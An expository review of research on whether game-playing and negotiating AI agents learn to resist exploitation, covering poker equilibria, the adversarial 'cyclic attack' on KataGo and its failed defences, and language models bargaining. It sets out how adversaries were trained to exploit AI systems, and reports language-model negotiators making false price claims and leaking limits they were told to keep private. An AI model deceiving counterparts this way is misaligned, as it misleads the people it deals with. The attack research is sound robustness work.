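The average share of the surplus has to include failed negotiations, which count as zero. A seller that closes every deal at $80 captures 50% of the surplus, while one that holds out for $92 and closes half of its deals captures 40%.

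An agent's share of the surplus, like a match result, also depends on whom it faces. Two equally pliable agents may split the surplus evenly and both look competent. Experimenters can reveal the weakness by running the same agent against hostile counterparts, such as buyers who call every bid their last. If a seller's share falls from 50% to 20%, the 30-point drop is a form of vulnerability in MacQueen and Wright's sense, with the hostile buyers as the specified set. The drop is only a lower bound on the loss a hostile buyer could cause, unless the experimenter has found the most damaging tactic.

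## Learning to withstand bluffs in poker-like games

An agent facing a possible bluff must call or fold without knowing the other player's hand, and it loses chips if it always calls or always folds. Kuhn poker, the smallest bluffing game in common use, is simple enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check or bet another chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. Whoever faces a bet calls or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

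### Why good players mix

In the simplest equilibrium of this game, the first player always checks. The second player then always bets with a king. They never bet with a queen, because an opponent holding a jack would fold and one holding a king would call. A player with a jack can win only by bluffing.

When the first player has a queen and faces a bet, calling costs one chip and wins three if the bet is a bluff, so it breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff. The second player gets kings and jacks equally often and bets every king, so bluffing with one jack in three produces that proportion. The first player should call with every queen if the second bluffs more often than this, and fold every queen if the second bluffs less often.

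Similar arithmetic determines how often the first player should call. A bluff risks one chip to win the two already in the pot, so it breaks even if the first player folds one time in three. When the second player has the jack, the first has a king half of the time and always calls with it. The first player must therefore fold a queen two times in three and call with it otherwise. The choice has to be random, because an opponent who could predict it would bluff only when the first player was going to fold.

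When both players keep to these proportions, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, the equilibrium value that *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports. If the second player stops bluffing but otherwise plays correctly, the first can win 1/18 of a chip per hand by betting kings and folding queens. If the second player bluffs with every jack, the first can win 1/6 by calling with every queen.

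The right proportions are hard to learn from reward. Against an opponent who calls with a queen exactly a third of the time, a learner with a jack earns the same on average whether it bluffs or checks, so it could always bluff or never bluff without changing its average reward. The mistake lowers its reward only when the opponent adjusts.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

In self-play, the opponent adjusts to the agent, but the adjustments don't settle down. If the agent calls too often, bluffing loses money and training makes it less frequent. Most of the remaining bets are then made with kings, so calling loses money and training makes that less frequent too, which soon makes bluffing profitable again.

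Let b be the probability of bluffing with a jack and c the probability of calling with a queen, and keep every other decision at equilibrium. If each side moves its own probability in the direction that raises its payoff, with step size η, the updates are

b ← b − (η/2)(c − 1/3)

c ← c + (η/2)(b − 1/3).

On a graph of b against c, each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²/4). With η = 0.2, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

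Rudolph and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms can't represent the mixed strategies that poker-like games require, because they estimate the value of each action and always take the best one.

The same trouble appears with neural networks. *GARIP* (2026) reports that naive self-play in Kuhn poker left an exploitability of 0.373, compared with 0.043 for fictitious play with exact best responses. Those figures are for the average of the policies over training. Averaging usually lowers exploitability, since policies that cycle around an equilibrium have an average close to it.

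Averaging a learner's policy over training can make it less exploitable, but slowly. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* describes a learner that played Kuhn poker and made each plan more likely the more chips it won. The exploitability gap of its average policy fell from 0.227 chips per hand after 4,096 rounds to 0.156 after 16,384. When the learner was also given what every other plan would have earned, the gap fell to 0.112. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which works through the whole game at every update, reached 0.004 after 4,096 updates.

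### A pull toward randomness and a limit on each step

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the learning rule so that the latest policy itself approaches an equilibrium. At each decision point, the new policy is

π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [ E_{A∼π} q(A) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t) ].

The first term is the average value of the actions that the new policy would choose, where q(A) is the estimated value of action A. Maximizing this term alone would put all the probability on the action with the highest current estimate.

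The second term penalises distance from a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, which is usually one that chooses uniformly at random. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two actions and a uniform magnet, the divergence is 0 for a policy that chooses both actions equally often and about 0.69 for a policy that always takes the same action.

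The third term penalises distance from the current policy π_t. A small step size η makes this penalty large, so the policy moves only a little at each update.

Suppose an agent calls 80% of the time, and calling and folding currently have equal value. An update based only on reward would not change the policy. With a uniform magnet, α = 0.2 and η = 1, one update reduces calling to about 76%. The agent therefore moves back toward an even mix of calling and folding when reward favors neither.

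Adding a similar pull to the bluffing equations can stop the outward spiral. For simplicity, assume the pull is proportional to the ordinary distance from a half-and-half mix. With a pull strength of α = 0.1 and a step size of η = 0.2, the learner gets about 1.5% closer to a resting point at each step. With steps five times as large, it moves about 3% farther away. The learner therefore needs both the penalty that creates the pull and the one that keeps its steps small.

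The agent doesn't settle exactly at the equilibrium, because the magnet keeps pulling on its policy. In this example it bluffs with 31% of jacks and calls with 37% of queens, when both figures should be 33%. Designers can weaken the magnet over time or move it. *GARIP* uses a running average of the agent's own policies as the magnet, which reduced exploitability in Kuhn poker to 0.076.

None of this requires an equilibrium solver. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a general-purpose algorithm with uses ranging from robots to language models. It also limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for randomness. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier bluffing studies because researchers chose the wrong settings, in particular too small a bonus.

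### Seven algorithms and 7,000 training runs

The researchers compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. Three were neural-network versions of game-theoretic methods: NFSP is based on fictitious play, PSRO on double oracle, and ESCHER on counterfactual regret minimisation. The seventh, R-NaD, is a less standard policy-gradient method that regularises the game's rewards.

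The five games have between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to choose. One is a form of Liar's Dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex on a three-by-three board, all with the opponent's moves hidden. In one version of each, a player who tries an occupied cell gets another try, and in the other the player loses the turn.

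For each combination of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the five settings with the lowest average exploitability, using ten new seeds for each. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the 7,000 runs took over 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

The generic methods did about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO mostly did poorly, although in one version of Hex it found a perfect strategy with only some seeds. NFSP and R-NaD matched the generic methods in a few cases but usually fell short. Direct matches between the trained agents gave much the same ranking.

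Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved that generic methods are better. Four of the games are fairly similar, and they tested only one fictitious-play method and one double-oracle method out of dozens. Better settings may exist outside the range they searched. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps, so the weaker ones might catch up with longer training.

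The selection of settings matters more to the question of what an agent can learn from experience. The networks learned only from the rewards of self-play, but the experimenters used an exact worst-case opponent to decide which of the 50 settings to keep. This added information that the rewards did not contain. A developer who saw only win rates might have picked settings that produced a much more exploitable agent. Every algorithm was tuned this way, so the comparison between them is still fair.

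An experiment by Reddi and colleagues suggests what happens with less tuning. They trained PPO and a value-based method, PQN, by self-play on Kuhn and Leduc poker, with one list of settings for each algorithm. In Kuhn poker, both did clearly better than random play, which has an exploitability of 0.458, but their exploitability kept oscillating. Versions that added fictitious play did better in both games but remained well short of equilibrium in Leduc.

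This seems to contradict the larger study, but differences between the games may explain some of the disagreement. Rudolph and colleagues argue that precision matters more in small games, because the same few situations recur and the agent needs nearly exact probabilities in each. In large games, an agent meets most situations for the first time, so sensible play in unfamiliar positions matters more. Differences in settings could account for the rest. Knowing only that an agent was trained with "PPO with self-play" is clearly not enough to predict whether it will be easy to bluff.

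### Solly at Liar's Poker

Dewey and colleagues could not compute exact exploitability for Solly, the Liar's Poker agent they trained with a version of R-NaD. In the smallest form of the game, each player gets three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns making higher bids on how many times a digit occurs across all hands, such as "four 2s", until everyone else challenges the last bidder. That bidder may then raise the bid once more or keep it. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

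Dewey and colleagues saved copies of Solly during training, froze each copy, and trained new opponents to exploit it. In the three-player game, an exploiter won about 1.0 units per round from copies with only 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 from much later copies. For comparison, a player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Solly had learned to avoid most of the early losses but was still far from safe.

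R-NaD comes with a convergence guarantee for two-player games, but not for games with three, so no theorem predicted this fall.

The two-player results show how much the choice of opponent matters.

| Solly's opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 units |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 units |
| Expert players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 units |
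| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 units |

The experts had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly did somewhat better against them when each player had five digits, winning 10 units per 100 hands, and when two experts were at the table, winning 17. The standard errors were 10 and 15 units, so the matches are too short to show which side is better. Solly also bluffed unusually. In the three-player game, it raised its own challenged bid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each expert.

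OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 calculated which bids were likely to be true, and bid accordingly. They generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, so they took other players' bids as a good guide to their hands. Their own bids were predictable for the same reason. The models' written reasoning showed no attempt to track Solly's habits over earlier rounds, although they could see the results of those rounds.

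When two copies of o3 played against Solly, this honesty accidentally helped one of them. The o3 that bid just before Solly won 15 units per 100 rounds, while Solly lost 3 and the other o3 lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suggest that each copy's bids revealed its digits to the other, much as if they had agreed on a strategy in advance. An agent can face something like collusion even when nobody intends it.

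### Poker programs that relied on solvers

The best-known poker programs instead resisted bluffs by computing how to respond. Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, trace these programs to the invention of counterfactual regret minimisation in 2007. In 2015, Cepheus used a variant of it to play almost perfectly in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix bet sizes. DeepStack and Libratus then beat professionals at the no-limit version, and Pluribus beat them in six-player games in 2019. Some of these systems also used neural networks and self-play, but all of them relied on algorithms designed to approximate an equilibrium.

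Their resistance took a lot of computing. Libratus used more than 15 million core-hours, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Later researchers have tried to get similar play from self-play alone. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, describes an agent trained with PPO against a league of strong earlier versions. The agent played competitively against equilibrium strategies in Kuhn and Leduc poker while also exploiting weak players.

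### How language models play without poker training

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bluffing, and they play poker far better than they did a few years ago. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play, and adjusted the results for luck. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the 65 that a player loses by always folding. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. GPT-5.4 lost 18, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 31.

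The models had no training on the benchmark and no tools, so their skill came from general training. Some of the remaining errors had little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 confused suited cards with unsuited ones in about 2% of its hands. Opus 4.6 once held three fours and described its hand as a king and queen with no pair.

Other errors were the kind that bluffers exploit. When an opponent raised before the shared cards came out, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its best hands and called with nearly all the others it played. A re-raise therefore revealed that GPT-5.3 held one of those few hands. Provost and colleagues found that the models chose a good action for each hand in isolation and mixed their actions much less than the equilibrium program did, which probably makes them highly exploitable.

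The benchmark can't measure how exploitable a model is, because the same arithmetic applies as in Kuhn poker. Provost and colleagues distinguish an action that loses money even against perfect play from a reasonable action taken too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so only the first kind of mistake loses money against it, and a model could bluff with every jack without losing anything extra.

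Contests that rank models against one another, such as Game Arena and Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, can't show whether agents learn to withstand bluffs either. In *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables.

### Teaching a language model to play

The obvious way to teach a language model about bluffs through reward is to let it play and reinforce whatever wins. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* They first found that several untrained models used rules of thumb instead of calculating, misjudged their hands, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o favored folding a king and a ten, which had about a 60% chance of winning. A smaller version of Qwen correctly concluded that it should fold a three and a ten, but then raised.

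The researchers trained several versions of the model. One imitated about 5,000 moves chosen by a solver, with written explanations, and then learned from the chips it won or lost in self-play. Another started with the same imitation but then learned from a solver's scores for each of its moves. A third skipped the imitation and learned only from the move-by-move scores. The table also includes ToolPoker, a version that learned to consult a solver during the game. The table gives the average total, in chips, over 100 games against four conventional poker programs.

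| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| No poker training | −36 | −73 |
| Imitation, then self-play for chips | 0 | −112 |
| Solver scores only | −2 | −59 |
| Imitation, then solver scores | +5 | −45 |
| ToolPoker, with a solver available in play | not tested | +7 |

In tiny Kuhn poker, training on chips won in self-play worked about as well as training on the solver's scores, but the version trained on chips got worse at Leduc. This is probably because the final result of a longer game is a poor guide to which move was at fault, a problem that also makes money pumps hard to learn from. The evidence is thin, because each total covers only 100 games and a single Leduc game can be worth up to 14 chips. The comparison also didn't include a version trained by imitation alone, so the imitation may have caused some of the decline.

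ToolPoker is the strongest player in the table, and it came within three chips of the equilibrium program it faced in Leduc. But it provides the least evidence about learned resistance, because the solver worked out how often to bluff, while the model learned when to call the solver and how to explain the solver's advice.

Maugin and Cazenave also used a solver, but only during training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional player, then trained it to prefer the solver's choices in 270,000 generated hands. The finished model, SpinGPT, beat the imitation-only version by 13 big blinds per 100 hands. Although they call the second stage reinforcement learning, the model never played out those hands or lost chips in them.

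This stage may also have left out how often to choose each action, which matters most against a bluffer. For each situation, the training data marked the solver's highest-value action as the right answer. When the solver mixes two actions of equal value, the label includes only one of them and not the proportions. SpinGPT matched the solver's choices 78% of the time, allowing for small differences in bet size, but this doesn't show whether it mixed actions correctly.

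The imitation-only version also beat Slumbot, a solver-based program, by 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 12.9, but only after Maugin and Cazenave added a rule that replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones. Before that, it lost heavily because it kept betting all its chips with 200 big blinds, a habit it had learned from short-stack tournaments, where such bets are sensible. Without the rule, what the model had learned did not carry over even to the same game with more chips.

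### Written guides and borrowed policies

Li and colleagues improved language models' play without training. Their system, PokerSkill, first uses ordinary code to analyse the cards and betting. It then gives the model the relevant parts of a strategy guide by experienced players, along with a short list of reasonable actions. The guide covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand, and limits how many large bets a player can make or call with a hand of a given strength. The models played against GTO Wizard AI.

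| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands, ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no model | – | 13.2 |

The models and the rules played better together than either did alone. The last row also shows that these scores are a poor measure of exploitability. Without a model, PokerSkill always takes the first action on its list, so an opponent who knew the rules could predict every move. Yet it lost no more to the equilibrium program than GPT-5.5 did with an ordinary prompt.

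Dewey and colleagues also found that models could play better with advice from a trained agent. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all lost to Solly at two-player Liar's Poker when they played without help. The researchers then added to the prompt, at every decision, the probability that Solly would choose each action. Most models improved, and some beat Solly. GPT-5.4 also needed less than a quarter as much reasoning per move. A model that simply copied Solly would have broken even, so the models that won evidently did more than copy it. But the advice came from an agent that had learned to bluff over billions of hands, and the models would lose the benefit if the advice were removed from the prompt.

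None of these studies trained a new opponent to exploit a language model. Cost is one obstacle in no-limit hold'em. Li and colleagues paid about 30 cents per hand for GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill, so training an exploiter for a million hands would cost around $300,000. Small games are much cheaper. Leduc poker has only 288 distinct situations where a player must act, so an experimenter could ask a model for its move 100 times in each, estimate its action probabilities from the 28,800 answers, and compute the best response to that strategy. Doing this before and after self-play training would show directly whether the model had learned to withstand bluffs.

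## Fresh opponents against superhuman Go programs

The clearest test of whether training against one attack teaches an agent to resist new ones comes from the board game Go. Researchers froze strong programs, trained new opponents to exploit them, retrained the programs against those opponents, and attacked again. Go has no hidden information and no offers, and a perfect player would never need to randomise. The results are therefore evidence about how well learned resistance generalises, but only weak evidence about how an agent would bargain.

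### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play. Before each move it searches ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate which side will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

The adversary trained in much the same way as KataGo, with two main differences. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo so that it could win some games to learn from. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or, once it had reached the latest, to that same version with more search.

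The first adversary exploited the way games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained stray enemy stones. The adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, then passed in reply and won. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost its next 1,000 games, but because of this built-in rule, not because KataGo had learned to resist it. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness that has been much harder to remove.

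This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

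The adversary is not good at Go. Amateurs beat it, although it beats a program that beats professionals.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. It plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

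An amateur can avoid this blunder almost every time, but KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The same weakness turned up in other programs. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary planned every move as if KataGo would reply, and it would have had no chance against either program by playing ordinary Go.

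People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. A human professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

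Winning by ordinary play is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start. Few people had expected him to win, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-made positions with the attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the newer networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move, still using a slightly different form of the cyclic attack.

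Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, investigated whether more or different training would make Go programs robust to such attacks. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and players in a zero-sum game need not sacrifice ordinary strength to become robust.

They began with two KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained more than twice as much on hand-made positions as the May 2023 network.

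For the second defence, they ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it again.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether groups are safe by a rule that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore used a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program took 563 GPU-days to train and won two of three games against professionals.

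All three programs resisted the original adversary. KataGo trained with hand-made positions never lost to it, the nine-round program lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the transformer lost 2.5%. Newly trained adversaries won much more often. The table gives their win rates by the number of positions the defending program examined per move. The last column compares the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the program it attacked.

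| Program and new adversary | 512 positions | 4,096 positions | 65,536 positions | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, 2023: "gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, 2023: cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, 2024: cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds: the next adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds: separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
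| Transformer: cyclic attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training the program had received, rather than its strength. Adapting the original adversary to beat it took about 410 GPU-days, less than training the transformer itself.

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Learning to resist cyclic attacks had evidently not protected it against this different kind of blunder.

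The defences still meant that serious attacks on the nine-round program took more compute, especially when the program searched deeply. The original adversary needed about 2,220 GPU-days to reach a 97% win rate against undefended KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. The adversary that followed the nine rounds had used about 7,340, counting its predecessors, and won only 59%. The separately trained adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions of the program, stalled at 4%.

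Gaining that protection made KataGo a weaker player. The original version, from before the nine rounds, won 66% of its games against the finished program when both examined 4,096 positions per move. The process also required finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

### Why the resistance did not carry over

One explanation is that self-play leaves gaps in the training data. Two copies of KataGo misjudge rings in the same way, so their games rarely include traps built around one, and the network trains on few examples of what happens next. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because the transformer had the same weakness, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling's related finding that self-play from the opening position can give a network too little practice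 in important positions deep in the game.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports similar evidence from a card game. It compares training recipes that differ in how often an agent plays fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of itself. The agent trained with a guaranteed minimum of fixed opponents did best against all four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models), but came near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Playing earlier versions of themselves seems to have prepared the other agents mainly for opponents like themselves.

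Gaps in self-play can't fully explain these losses, though. In the nine-round defence, KataGo had plenty of examples, because almost a fifth of its games were against an opponent using a cyclic attack. It learned to beat each version and then lost to the next, which might differ only in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A person who understands the trap captures the inside group first, whatever its shape, but KataGo's network apparently learned something much narrower.

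To find the source of the problem, Wang and colleagues compared the network's responses to two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few channels in one layer responded very differently. Training against the attack had changed the same channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. The defence therefore seems to have changed the right part of the network without producing a general rule.

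These explanations are compatible, because if a network learns the trap one shape at a time, it has to train on nearly every shape, and Go allows an enormous number. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might work. But all the adversaries in their nine rounds used some form of the cyclic attack, and a tenth round might well have produced another variant. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on training language models against an automated attacker, reports that adding many different defenders made the attacker's methods more varied.

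Adversarial training should be able to cover more of the possible attacks in a small game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that it made agents more robust to new attacks in one such game. In the same study, an agent trained by self-play without adversarial training earned 240 points in a cooperative cooking game with its usual partner, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses.

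Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest training against a population of opponents, as double oracle does. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the video game *Street Fighter*, a newly trained exploiter did worse against most agents trained with such methods than against one trained as a single player. But exploiters could still beat these agents, and the study concludes that it is difficult to use existing methods to train agents that are hard to exploit.

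### Is the attacker realistic?

One could object that nobody meets an opponent like this in ordinary play. Training the adversary took the equivalent of six years on one chip, against a fixed program that it could play without limit. The attacker could also run KataGo's network on any position, though it could not see the network's weights. The hostile sellers that Liu and colleagues used to test their buyer may be closer to what a deployed agent usually faces.

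KataGo's history partly supports this objection. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they trained their adversaries. An attacker without a frozen copy of KataGo might never have found the weaknesses.

An attack is much easier to copy than to discover. Pelrine learned this one from game records alone, and players have used it against FineArt, whose owner, Tencent, does not publish its code. An attack found by searching against one open program therefore also worked against a closed one. Attackers need a frozen copy to search for new attacks, but this is a weak barrier when anybody can download the program, as with KataGo, and train against it in private.

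Regular updates did not solve the problem either. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network. They suggest that a program might do better if it kept learning while an attacker was probing it, but they did not test this.

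The objection is stronger as a point about how to interpret the win rates. They show that KataGo has a weakness and how much computing it took to find, but they don't measure how often KataGo would lose to its usual opponents. For most users, it remained an excellent Go player.

### Go programs since 2024

The networks in these experiments are now out of date. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). They started 720 games against the original adversary from positions in which a ring had already formed. A purely convolutional network lost to the attack 70% of the time, and the hybrid lost 24% of the time.

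Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network's poor result suggests that a network can develop this blind spot without self-play, perhaps because such rings are rare in human games too. The hybrid's better result shows that the type of network matters more than Tseng and colleagues' experiment implied. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and the earlier defences had also done well against the old adversary.

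KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. The release notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training them, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a freshly trained adversary. The 2024 results therefore remain the best direct evidence on KataGo, and they give no reason to assume its newer networks are safe from such adversaries.

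Work on another game shows why agents still need to be tested against opponents trained to exploit them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*. Agents that were closely matched in direct play differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, though the study trained only one such opponent per agent.

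## How language models are talked into bad deals

Finding KataGo's weakness took a lot of computing, but language models with no training in bargaining are much easier to exploit. They give money away readily, sometimes to a customer who only asks for a discount.

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price it should accept, because at anything worse it would do better without a deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the surplus equally.

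### Opening too close to the limit

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000, so the surplus was $10,000. Neither side knew the other's limit.

Suppose the seller opens at $228,000. Before the buyer has made an offer, the seller has already limited itself to at most $3,000 of the surplus. The buyer offers $225,000, they split the difference, and the house sells for $226,500, which gives the seller 15% of the surplus. If the seller had opened at $235,000 and the buyer had still offered $225,000, splitting the difference would have made the price $230,000 and the seller's share 50%.

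The models behaved much like the first seller. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the sellers' offers centred on $226,500 to $228,000. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, so the seller typically gained nothing from the sale. People given the same task settled at about $230,000. Sellers running on three of the four models also often revealed their reservation price to the buyer, although they had been told not to.

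Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides a better or worse alternative to the deal, and either more or less time. The price mostly didn't move, though it should have. When the prompt described the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six situations, and GPT-4.1-nano's was never below $233,800. GPT-4o-mini favoured the buyer and GPT-4.1-nano favoured the seller, whichever side had the stronger position.

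All the negotiations were over the same house with the same pair of limits, and a buyer might well offer $225,000 anyway because it is a round number. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't bargain better, which is hard to establish from four small models made by one company.

### Knowing more and getting less

A negotiator who knows the other side's reservation price should do well by offering something just inside that limit and holding firm. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with five newer models, each playing both sides in sales of cheap groceries. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

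When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus fairly evenly. When only one side knew both limits, that side did worse in every case. The table gives the better-informed side's average share of the surplus.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
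| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The opening offers explain much of this. The uninformed side knew only a range of possible limits, and about two thirds of the time it opened with a price the other side could not accept. The informed side opened with a more moderate price and conceded more. In the rice example, an informed buyer might open at $1.20 and an uninformed seller at $2.40. If they then concede at the same rate, they meet at $1.80, and the seller gets 80% of the surplus because it did not know that $2.40 was above the buyer's limit.

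The informed agents tried to mislead their counterparts. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A model that rated the transcripts scored the counterparts as mildly credulous, but the false claims did not get the informed agents better prices.

Most contracts have terms besides the price, so an agent can also profit by trading one term for another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each copy had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. A skilled seller would use such a list to give up terms it cared little about in exchange for terms it valued.

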